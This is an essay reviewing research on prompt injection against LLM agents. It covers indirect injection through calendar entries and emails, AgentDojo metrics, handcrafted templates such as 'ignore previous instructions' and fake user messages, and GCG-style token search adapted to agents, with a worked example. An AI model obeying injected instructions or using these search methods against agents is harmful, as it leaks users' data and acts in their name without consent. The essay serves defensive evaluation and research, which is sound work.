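# Whether prompt injection attacks on LLM agents can be made principled

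## How prompt injection works on an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text and to follow instructions in ordinary language. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model carries them out as if the user or the developer had written them. If the model only produces text, the result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. An agent, however, acts through tools such as email, files or a browser over several steps, so an injection can make it send money, delete a document or forward private data to a stranger. In October 2025, the week OpenAI released a browser with a built-in agent, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes and discusses Stuckey's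 post in *Prompt injection*.

People have found most of the strongest injections by trying wordings until one worked. This makes defences hard to judge, since a defence that stops everything its designers tried may have been tested only against weak attacks. A principled attack would instead use a method with a stated objective, a search procedure and some explanation of why the result works.

A user asks an assistant who else is on the guest list for a networking event on 26 May. The assistant can read the user's calendar and send email. Among the usual details, the event's text contains an instruction to send a short greeting, under a particular subject line, to an address the user has never seen. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested this case on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and two very different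 injections both made the agent send the email. The greeting is harmless, but an attacker could obtain a security code or a bank statement the same way.

### The agent's loop

Agents commonly follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought about what to do next, names a tool and its arguments, and receives the result. It then repeats these steps with the result added to everything it has already read. Some developers leave out the written thought and have the model produce the tool call directly. Others add a lookup in a document database before the model starts, according to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

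For the calendar question, the loop starts with the developer's system prompt, which sets out the assistant's role and describes its tools, and the user's request. The model responds with a call to a calendar search tool, with 26 May as the argument. The model cannot run the search itself, so ordinary software around it parses the call, runs it and returns the event's entry as text. In a normal run, the model finds the guests in that entry and answers the user, and the loop ends. In the attacked run, the entry also contains the attacker's instruction, and the model next outputs a call to the email tool with the attacker's recipient, subject and message. The software runs this call as it ran the first, unless someone has added a check.

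An attacker can inject instructions without contacting the assistant directly and without any carelessness by the user. The attacker only has to put text where the assistant will read it, and sending an invitation is often enough to put text in a user's calendar. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced indirect prompt injection (instructions placed by a third party in content the model retrieves), lists other methods. An attacker can publish a web page and wait for a search to bring it up, send an email that an assistant will process, or get users to copy and paste the text. The text can also be hidden from the user. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, picked up instructions that the page did not display. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

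### One sequence of tokens

A model may follow instructions in a calendar entry largely because of the form in which it receives the conversation. An LLM takes as input a single sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each encoded as a number. Software therefore has to flatten a conversation with several participants into one string, using a chat template, a fixed format that differs from model to model. The template inserts markers to show where the system prompt, the user's request, each tool result and the model's own reply begin. In the calendar case, the sequence starts with the assistant's role and tools, followed by the question about guests and then the text of the event, which contains the injection.

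Only those markers distinguish the parts. Hofer and colleagues point out that nothing in the model's architecture separates them, and the injected sentence passes through the same attention mechanism (which weighs earlier tokens when producing the next one) as the user's question. Training can teach a model to give less authority to whatever follows a tool marker, but this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for text that overcomes it.

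Wang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of trust. Conventional programs take different kinds of input through separate interfaces, while an agent keeps the system prompt and user request, which it should trust, in the same context as tool results, which it should not trust. Retrieved document collections and training data fall in between, since most researchers treat them as safe but a few study attacks through them.

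An agent that ignored every instruction in its tool results would fail at some ordinary requests. One test task in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is to pay a bill stored in a text file, which an agent can only do by acting on the payment details in the file. Wang and colleagues cite configuration files and conditional requests, where the user has in effect authorised the agent to let what it reads determine what it does. The agent therefore has to work out which directions in its data serve the user's request, because no marker identifies them.

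### How injection differs from jailbreaking

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The two attacks share techniques but have different attackers. A jailbreak comes from the user, who wants the model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. An indirect injection comes from a third party, and the user is the victim. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections hurt particular users by leaking their data, or by changing files and sending messages in their name.

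Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in what counts as success, which matters a good deal when automating the attack. A jailbreak succeeds if the forbidden text appears in any phrasing, whereas the calendar injection succeeds only if the agent calls the email tool with the right address, subject and message. If the agent says it will send the email but doesn't, the attack has failed. Longer goals are even harder to achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to make a travel agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal information. Their attack never achieved both, though the agent often did one.

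Injection is easier in another respect, because the action it requests can be an ordinary one. The assistant sends short emails for its user every day, and sending one for an attacker is wrong only because of who asked for it. Training a model to refuse dangerous content probably gives little protection against such requests. It may help when the request is suspicious on its face, since the same researchers found that injections rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

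### What the attacker can see and know

Researchers sort attackers first by their access to the target model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- White-box access means having the model's weights. The attacker can observe its internal states and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output.
- Black-box access with token probabilities lets the attacker send any input and see the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.
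- Black-box access to replies only gives the attacker the finished text and nothing else.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Qwen has the first kind of access. Outsiders usually have one of the other two when a company hosts the model on its own servers. Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025, and 28 of them assumed black-box access. They also note that agents leak information in ways a chatbot does not, through logs, stored memories and the visible effects of their actions. In the calendar case, the attacker learns that the injection worked when the greeting arrives.

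An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge of the situation. An attacker with what Hofer and colleagues call single-task knowledge knows that this user will ask about the guest list for this event, and can tailor the injection to that question. A task-universal attacker knows only the kind of work the assistant does, such as calendar and email, and needs one text that works whatever the user asks. The agent's context makes this easier because it already contains the tool descriptions and the user's data, so the injection can rely on them instead of spelling out every detail.

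An injection that gets the user's or model's name wrong can be less effective than one that uses no names. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An injection that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Naming both correctly raised the success rate only slightly, to 47.7%, but a wrong user name lowered it to 23.2% and a wrong model name to 23.7%.

Nasr et al. and Hofer et al. both assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and Nasr et al. also allow a large computing budget. Many real attackers have neither. The assumption follows a long-standing rule in cryptography. It suits testing whether a defence holds at all, but is less useful for estimating how often anyone will break that defence in practice.

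### AgentDojo

Most of the experiments on agents need a place where an email can go astray without consequences. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, is the usual choice. It simulates four domains and fills them with invented data. Each has a set of user tasks and a set of injection tasks, and pairing every user task with every injection task in the same domain gives the test cases. The first version had 629:

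| Domain | What the agent handles | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud drive | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car rentals | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The simulated data contains injection points, which are placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or the description of an event. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so an attack can pick placeholders that the agent will reach. The attack is a small function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder. The agent then runs as usual, calling tools that change the simulated inbox or bank account. User tasks take up to 18 calls.

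Two programs then compare the state of the environment before and after the run. One checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and the other checks whether it did what the attacker wanted. In the calendar case, the second program can look for a sent message that matches the attacker's goal. Earlier work had often used another language model as the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that can take over the agent might also take over the judge.

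AgentDojo is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers. Hofer and colleagues count over 900 pairs in it, of which they used 80 to keep attack optimisation manageable. The benchmark does simplify. In the original version, each run contains a single user request, so an injection cannot stay dormant until a later one, and the injected text can have any length or format. Results also depend heavily on the domain. The first attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of Slack cases, perhaps because the attacker there controls much of what the tools return.

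### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the agent carries out the injection task. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, and researchers measure it with and without an attack. An agent may complete both tasks in the same run, naming the guests and sending the attacker's email. That run counts towards the ASR, but Debenedetti and colleagues do not count it towards utility under attack, because they require the agent to complete the user's task correctly with no side effects from the injection.

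A low attack success rate (ASR) can make a weak agent look secure. In 2024 tests, attacks succeeded in under 1% of cases against Command R+ and 48% against GPT-4o. But with no attack present, Command R+ completed only a quarter of the user tasks, while GPT-4o completed 69%. A model that struggles to use an email tool for its user will also struggle to use it for an attacker, so a low ASR is meaningful only if the agent also has reasonable utility, measured by the share of user tasks it completes.

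A third measure, Success@N, is the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds. It matters more than ASR to an attacker who can send several invitations. Hofer and colleagues set N to four, with a fresh optimisation run for each attempt, and executed every resulting injection six times because agents' behaviour varies between runs. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, one of their automated attacks had an ASR of 4.7% but a Success@4 of 30%.

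### The first handcrafted attacks

The term "prompt injection" is older than most of the research on it. Willison, who popularized it in September 2022, credits a Twitter user with coining it on 13 May of that year. The early demonstrations were direct injections, in which the user typed the hostile text. Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would return a taunt chosen by the attacker instead of the translation its prompt asked for. According to Hackaday (2022), he then added extensive warnings to the prompt, but GPT-3 still returned the taunt. Willison compared the flaw to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but Debenedetti and colleagues observe that LLMs have no formal way to tell the two apart.

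In November 2022, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro) divided attacks on GPT-3 into goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. Three months later, Greshake and colleagues put the hostile text in content that the model retrieves, and demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat and code-completion tools. They also wrote their injections by hand.

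A few types of template came out of this period and the year after it. One tells the model to disregard what came before, and another does the same more urgently. A third poses as an item on a to-do list. A fourth imitates a message from the user, asking the model to do the attacker's task before the original one. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried all four on GPT-4o, the first three succeeded in about 4% to 6% of cases and the fourth in roughly half (their paper gives both 48% and 58%). The model and the attackers' goals were the same throughout, so changing the wording made about a tenfold difference. Debenedetti and colleagues had come across the stronger template in preliminary experiments. Manual templates still accounted for 16 of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, and in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported that skilled people working by trial and error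 routinely beat the existing automated attacks.

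## What a principled attack would need

Researchers have already replaced guesswork with a routine method for one kind of attack on neural networks. An image classifier assigns a picture a label such as "cat". An attacker can often make it assign a wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and anyone who has the classifier's weights can search for such a change with a short program. Nasr and colleagues concede that their automated attacks on LLMs are less reliable than that program.

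### The attack on image classifiers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem in one line:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, written as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. The attacker chooses $\delta$, the change to the picture, from $S$, the set of allowed changes. Usually $S$ contains every change that changes no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. The attacker tries to maximize the loss $L$, which rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label.

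The standard way to raise it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The picture after $t$ steps is $x^t$. The gradient, $\nabla_x L$, shows for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2. Four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

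A climb like this could easily stop at a poor local peak. To check, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. For each picture, the runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though a few isolated, more damaging changes might still exist. This made PGD useful for testing, because if it fails against a classifier, other gradient attacks will probably fail too. They also ran PGD during training so that the classifier learned from the attacks. The best resulting networks kept over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

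Nasr and colleagues recall that programs of this kind, which needed little compute, broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. But a person still had to work out what the program's search should maximise against each defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an adaptive attack as one that someone designs after the defender has completely specified the defence, with full knowledge of how it works, and rethinks whenever the defender changes it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports breaking thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

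### The objective for an agent

Hofer and colleagues write the corresponding problem for prompt injection as follows:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_\theta\left(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\right)$$

In the calendar example, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the text that the attacker puts in the event. The attacker can't control $x_{\text{fixed}}$, which includes the assistant's role, the descriptions of its tools and the user's question about the guest list. The function $C$ places the injection inside the calendar entry and combines everything into the sequence that the model reads. The weights $\theta$ are those of Qwen3-4B. The target output $y^{*}$ is what the attacker wants the model to produce next, such as a reply saying that it will send the greeting to the attacker's address. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model produces exactly that reply, which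 is the product of the probabilities it gives to each of the reply's tokens in turn. The $\arg\max$ is the injection that makes this probability largest.

This injection only has to work for one question about one event. For a universal attack, Hofer and colleagues add up the probabilities over $k$ cases:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_\theta\left(y^{*(i)} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)}, x_{\text{adv}})\right)$$

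The superscript $i$ numbers the cases. Case 1 could be the guest-list question with the greeting as the attacker's goal. In case 2, the user might ask for a summary of unread email while the attacker wants a file deleted. The fixed context and the target change with each case, but $x_{\text{adv}}$ has no superscript because the same text must work in every case. Since the goals differ, Hofer and colleagues used the search to find an opening and a closing passage, and inserted each case's goal between them. They searched over 18 pairs of user and injection tasks.

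Summing the probabilities of the target outputs can favour an injection that works well in one case but almost never in another. For example, suppose one injection gives the target outputs in two cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and another gives 0.4 and 0.4. The first has the higher sum, 0.91 against 0.8, although it almost never works in the second case. The gradient-based version of the attack avoids this by minimising the average negative logarithm of the probabilities. A near-zero probability has a very large negative logarithm, so this version ranks the second injection higher.

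### What the attacker on an agent lacks

The formula for agents resembles the one for images, but it has no set $S$ of allowed changes. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a bound suited images because the correct label depends on the picture. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an interesting attack, but a limit on the change to each pixel, such as 8/255 of the brightness range, keeps the correct answer the same. A calendar entry, however, can contain any text, and the attacker may write all of it. Researchers can impose a limit, as Hofer and colleagues did when they gave their gradient-based attack 30 tokens to vary, but nothing about the problem requires that number, and a real attacker can use more. Without a bound, it is also harder to say what a defence has achieved. A classifier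 with a low loss for every change in $S$ is safe from all of those changes, whereas a defence against injections has usually been shown only to withstand the attacks that somebody tried.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{150}$ possible strings of just 30 tokens. Size alone need not be a problem, since images also have a vast number of variants, but a pixel can be made slightly brighter and the loss will change slightly with it. Tokens are discrete. There is no token halfway between "please" and "urgent", so a gradient can point in a direction where no token lies. Nasr and colleagues also note that a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. In one comparison by Hofer and colleagues, choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradient.

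An attacker without the weights cannot compute gradients and may learn only whether the attack succeeded. AgentDojo's check gives the same score to an injection that gets the agent to send the greeting to a mistyped address as to one that the agent ignores, so the result can't be used to choose which one to improve. For their black-box attack, Hofer and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5-mini, read the agent's first response and score its apparent intent to follow the attacker from 1 to 10. This rewards partial progress, but the score only roughly predicts success. When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks that GPT-5-mini counted as successes passed AgentDojo's check.

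The target $y^{*}$ is hard to choose because only the right tool call counts as success. The call itself is the obvious choice, but it takes many tokens, and one misplaced character can invalidate it. Hofer and colleagues instead used a sentence in which the agent agrees to perform the action, and this worked better than the tool call in a small comparison. However, the search then maximises the probability that the agent agrees, and the agent may still not perform the action. Any single target is also too narrow, because the agent could send the same email after many different opening sentences. The attacker wants to maximise the combined probability of every response that ends with the email sent, but nobody can list them all. Tasks that take several tool calls make this problem worse, since the formula covers only one output.

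### Four working criteria

None of the papers discussed so far defines a principled attack. The four criteria below are a working definition, based on what made PGD useful rather than taken from any one author:

- The attack has an explicit objective, and its designers can say how that objective relates to the agent carrying out the injection task.
- Its search is repeatable. Another team that follows the same procedure gets similar results, and a larger budget gives better ones.
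- Its results hold beyond the case on which the search ran, for example on other user tasks or other models.
- There is an explanation of why it works that predicts, before the test, where it will succeed and where it will fail.

The second criterion is easy to satisfy by accident, because almost any attack succeeds more often with more tries. A fixed template with an independent 5% chance of working on each try has about an 18.5% chance of working at least once in four tries, even though it involves no search. A search should therefore succeed more often than the same number of plain retries, and ideally it should level off at a similar value from different starting points, as PGD did.

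An attack can extend beyond the case it was built for if the same text works on other cases, or if the method can find new text for each one. A pixel change computed for one picture may not fool the classifier on another, but anyone can run PGD again on the new picture. A repeatable method is enough for someone testing a defence, who can run the search again for each task. An attacker who can send only one calendar invitation, and cannot query the assistant beforehand, needs text that will work on an assistant it wasn't tested on.

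PGD does least well on the fourth criterion. We know why following a gradient raises the loss, but Rando and colleagues say the field has struggled to understand why image classifiers have these vulnerabilities. It would be unreasonable to dismiss an attack on agents for lacking a full theory when even PGD lacks one. A modest explanation could still be useful if it predicted, say, which of two untested injections would work better on a new task.

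Most published attacks do not yet meet these standards. In their February 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues classed 23 of the 37 attack papers as heuristic and 14 as optimisation-based. Of the heuristic papers, 16 use manual templates, three have a language model write the injections from given rules, and four disguise the text in another format, such as an encoding or a file layout. Six of the optimisation papers use gradients. The other eight use genetic algorithms, which vary and recombine the best candidates, or sampling methods, including reinforcement learning.

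The count is only a rough measure of progress. Wang and colleagues chose the papers by hand from two Google Scholar searches, and they included attacks on language models and applications that are not agents. An optimisation paper may also meet the first two criteria and miss the others, for instance if its method produces a gibberish string that works on one model for reasons nobody can explain. A handwritten template with a clear idea behind it could do better on the fourth criterion. The survey's more useful finding is probably that most defences and benchmarks still rely on heuristic templates for testing, so their results reveal little about how a defence would fare against the 14 papers' methods.

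### Whether stronger attacks are worth pursuing

Nasr and colleagues doubt that attacks on LLMs should be modelled on attacks on image classifiers. In computer security, experts usually write the best attacks by hand for a particular system, using software as an aid. They see image attacks as an exception and LLM attacks as a return to the norm. They also note that automated attacks on LLMs are slow and need a lot of tuning. GCG, the best-known gradient method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise 20 tokens, or 256,000 queries in total. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their own automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

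The human result is impressive, but the comparison favours the humans, because more than 500 people entered the competition and they "collectively" solved a case if any one of them did. Nasr and colleagues also broke most of 12 published defences with automated methods, by adapting existing attack ideas to each one. This is closer to the image case than their conclusion suggests, because a person fitted the attack to the defence and a machine did the search. They do accept that machines handle some security problems well, such as cracking passwords, where the attack reduces to a simple search. The disagreement is about whether prompt injection can become that kind of problem.

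Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the move to LLMs, and that another decade of work may produce little progress. Their argument about definitions is strongest for jailbreaks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful text. It is weaker for injections because, as they say in their own case study of prompt injection, the goal is often clear, such as sending an unauthorised email, and researchers can measure success directly. Their other complaints apply in full. The space of possible injections has no limit, and companies update their models without notice, so researchers may be unable to reproduce a result a month later. They also complained that few open models worked well as agents, but Hofer and colleagues have since eased that problem by running complete attacks on small open-weight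 agents.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow, formal problems, as the image researchers did. For injections, this might mean fixing the length of the text and where it appears. Some other researchers reply that such a problem is a toy, and that the field was right to move on to real systems. The history of image attacks gives some support to both sides. Work on the bounded image problem produced attacks that people could trust and defences they could measure, but Rando and colleagues concede that the problem remains largely unsolved. A principled attack on agents would perhaps lead to better measurements of failure before it led to any fix.

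Another objection is that researchers may learn little from a stronger attack. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an April 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, Rando compares jailbreak research to the competition for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. He separates papers that find a new vulnerability from papers that exploit a known one somewhat better, and thinks the second kind has little academic interest. If role-play is already known to jailbreak models, a new fictional scenario that works 5% more often adds almost nothing. As evidence, he says that researchers still test defences with the original GCG and ignore its slightly improved successors.

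The continued use of the original GCG may show that testers use whatever attack is most readily available, not that better attacks would be worthless. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers run GCG against new defences without adapting it, and so declare weak defences strong. Rando's case is persuasive when the target has no defence and is already known to be vulnerable. It is weaker when a designer claims that a defence works, because an attack that exploits an old weakness can disprove that claim. Rando allows for this in his essay for ICLR Blogposts, where he welcomes attacks on systems believed to be robust and work on new settings, including agents.

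In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) defends his attacks against criticism from a professor whose defences he had broken. He admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it. He argues that nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about, and that no standard benchmark can reveal all flaws, because the only attack that matters is the one designed for the defence in question. He also says researchers should first report a flaw privately if the owner can patch it, but should usually publish at once if no patch can fix it.

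Injections fall on both sides of that line. A company can train its model to resist one particular wording, but Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) describes injections as infinite in number and impossible to block as a class. By Carlini's reasoning, researchers should publish the general weakness promptly and give companies time to deal with specific exploits. A search method is harder to place because it can produce new wordings as fast as a company blocks the old ones, which makes it valuable for testing and useful to criminals. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their algorithm, but believe that secrecy would do more harm by leaving people to rely on defences that don't work. That seems right for defences already in use, though Nasr and colleagues don't estimate either harm.

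Carlini's point about tailored attacks rules out a fixed injection, or a fixed program run unchanged against every defence, but the four criteria require neither. A person can write the defence into the objective and leave the search to a machine. Nasr and colleagues did this when they attacked detectors, which are separate models that flag suspicious text. After each attempt, they gave the search the detector's confidence score, so that it could look for injections that both influenced the agent and escaped detection.

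## Gradient search over tokens

PGD moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. An attacker can't move a word slightly, so a gradient attack on text has to use the gradient to choose between whole tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard way to do this. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for testing attacks and defences, reports that most optimisation-based injection attacks build on GCG.

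Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed GCG as a jailbreak. They left a forbidden question unchanged and searched for a string of tokens to put after it that would make the model open its reply by agreeing and restating the request, since a model that has begun to comply usually continues. They included the restatement because a suffix could make the model say "Sure" without answering the question, for example by telling it to forget the question and tell a joke.

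### One step, with invented numbers

GCG's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target output, and GCG lowers it by changing only the attacker's tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, the attacker controls two positions, which now hold "lamp and", and the loss is 4.0. The model then gives the target output a probability of $e^{-4.0}$, or about 1.8%.

The software writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. All the entries are 0 except for a 1 at the token in use, so "lamp" is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The model's first operation is to multiply this vector by a table of numbers. The software can therefore compute how the loss would respond if any entry grew a little, although an entry of 0.01 corresponds to no real text. A single backward pass through the model gives this gradient for every token at every position:

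| Position | red | fish | soon | lamp | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (now "lamp") | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second (now "and") | 0.3 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Replacing "lamp" with "soon" changes the entry for "lamp" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "soon" from 0 to 1. The predicted change is −1.4 − 0.1 = −1.5, which would lower the loss to 2.5. Every swap at the first position subtracts the same 0.1, so GCG can rank those swaps by the raw numbers in the row.

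GCG next makes a shortlist of the most promising tokens at each position. With two per position, these are "soon" and "red" for the first, and "fish" and "soon" for the second. It draws some of these four swaps at random, here three, and runs each resulting text through the model to get its true loss:

| Candidate | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| soon and | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| red and | 3.0 | 3.1 |
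| lamp fish | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The greedy choice is "red and", which raises the target's probability to about 4.5%. The search then computes a new gradient from there.

The swap predicted to lower the loss most actually raised it. A gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, but a swap replaces one token entirely with another, so GCG checks its candidates with forward passes. The published algorithm also doesn't compare the candidates with the current text, so if they are all worse, it takes the least bad one and the loss rises.

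With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 30 positions, there are three million possible swaps at each step. Running a forward pass for each would take too much compute, so GCG uses the gradient to rank them all at once and usually shortlists 256 tokens per position.

Small choices in the search can apparently matter a great deal. AutoPrompt, an older method, also uses gradients and forward passes, but it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, an open chat model, GCG produced the exact target string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. Two methods that search over continuous approximations of text never produced it.

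### Adapting GCG to an agent

GCG needs a fixed context to place its tokens in, but an agent builds up its context as it works. Hofer (2025) addresses this in his master's thesis, *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*. He put a different marker in each place an attacker could write, ran the agent on the user's task, and noted which marker it read first. He then saved the conversation up to that point and replaced the marker with the attack's tokens. The search considers only the agent's next reply in this saved conversation.

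Hofer and colleagues got an ASR of about 13% when the target for that reply was a sentence of agreement, against about 5% when it was the tool call's JSON, the structured text that invokes a tool. Hofer gives two reasons besides the length and fragility of JSON. First, agents tend to acknowledge a request in words before calling a tool, so an attack with a JSON target has to suppress that habit as well as redirect the agent. Second, when a task needs several calls, forcing the first one gives the agent no reason to continue, whereas a stated intention might. A fixed template ("Ok, I will do the following") read unnaturally, and he worried that the model could agree in these words without acting, so he had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrite each goal as something an agent would plausibly say.

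The injection states the attacker's goal in a plain sentence that the search never changes. Hofer and colleagues optimised 15 tokens before this sentence and 15 after it. On the Workspace tasks, this gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 14%, compared with 8% when all 30 tokens came before the sentence and 3% when all came after.

The tokens that the search optimises may change when they are written out as text and tokenised again. If the search settles on "ham" followed by "mer", the attacker can only write "hammer" in the calendar entry, and the assistant's software may encode that as a single token, which the search never tested. Hofer and colleagues converted each candidate to text and back, and rejected it if the tokens changed. They also allowed only printable ASCII characters, because tool results pass through data formats that can alter other characters. Hofer's thesis treats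 the gap between optimisation and deployment as a bigger obstacle to automated attacks than the lack of gradients.

Each run tested 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, or 204,800 in all, and took about 1.5 hours on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. Four runs for each of the 80 task pairs would take roughly 480 GPU-hours per model. The resulting injections had an ASR of 23.0% on Qwen3-4B, and the task-universal version reached 24.1%. A task-universal run took 21.9 hours, so it uses less computing time than separate runs once an attacker has about 15 tasks to cover. Hofer and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks may help the search escape local optima, although a difference of 1.1 percentage points is weak evidence for that.

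These figures, for a model with no defence, are better than they look because GCG roughly doubled the success rate of stating the goal as a bare instruction. The bare instruction worked in about 25% of Slack cases and 20% of Banking cases but almost never in Workspace or Travel, an average of about 11%. A language model searching in plain English did better still, at about 45%.

GCG succeeds much more often when the attacker needs no tool call. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that read one long document in a single model call. GCG obtained a favourable verdict on papers and résumés every time, got code approved in 92% of cases, and placed a link in an email summary in 81%.

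However, much of this success did not depend on optimisation. The bare instruction also worked every time on papers and résumés, so GCG could not improve on it there. GCG raised the success rate from 34% on code and 21% on email. A handwritten template, worded as if from someone in authority, did about as well as GCG. Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded 87% of the time on code and 70% on email in one table, and 94% and 97% in another. They used 100 documents for each task and warn against reading much into small differences.

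### Gradients against random proposals

At each step, GCG uses the target model's gradient to shortlist tokens, then uses forward passes to rank the candidates. Hofer and colleagues, following an earlier experiment by Pandya and others, tested whether the gradient was helping. They replaced the shortlist with randomly chosen tokens and kept the rest of the method and its settings the same.

On Qwen3-4B, with the Slack and Workspace tasks, random proposals had an ASR of about 33%, compared with about 25% for gradient-guided ones. At least one of four attempts succeeded on about 67% of pairs with random proposals and 50% with gradient-guided ones. These results weaken the case for gradient guidance, the most obvious way to adapt the image attack to text.

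The random version still searches, testing a batch of candidates at every step and keeping the one with the lowest loss, so small gains accumulate over hundreds of steps. It also still needs the probability of the target reply, so an attacker who sees only finished text can't run it. But it doesn't need gradients, so an attacker with token probabilities could in principle run it if allowed about 200,000 queries.

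Its lead over the gradient version probably means little. The two domains contribute 40 task pairs, so 67% against 50% is a difference of about seven pairs. It's safer to conclude that the gradient gave no visible advantage. Hofer and colleagues think the loss changes too irregularly from one token to the next for local gradients to help much, as with the misleading "soon" in the toy example. Alternatively, the gradient may have reduced the loss faster without raising the success rate, because a higher probability of agreeing doesn't reliably lead to the tool call. We can't tell from the success rates alone which explanation is right.

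Hofer and colleagues cite RAILS, a 2026 jailbreak method that uses no gradients and reportedly matches methods that do. RAILS did far worse on a different problem in *Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026), which gave 33 published attacks the same amount of computation to search for inputs that make a model output ten random tokens. RAILS ended with an average loss of 13.0, compared with 4.4 for GCG, which uses gradients. The other three methods without gradients ended between 10.5 and 15.7. Two of those three lost parts designed for jailbreaks when they were adapted to this problem, but RAILS needed no such change.

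Both results make sense if gradients matter most for unusual targets. Ordinary language is unlikely to make a model output ten random tokens, so the search has to find a very specific input. An injection already states the attacker's goal in English, and agreeing to it is a natural reply. Many different strings around the goal may be enough to make the model comply, and random sampling would find some of them. Neither experiment tested this conjecture.

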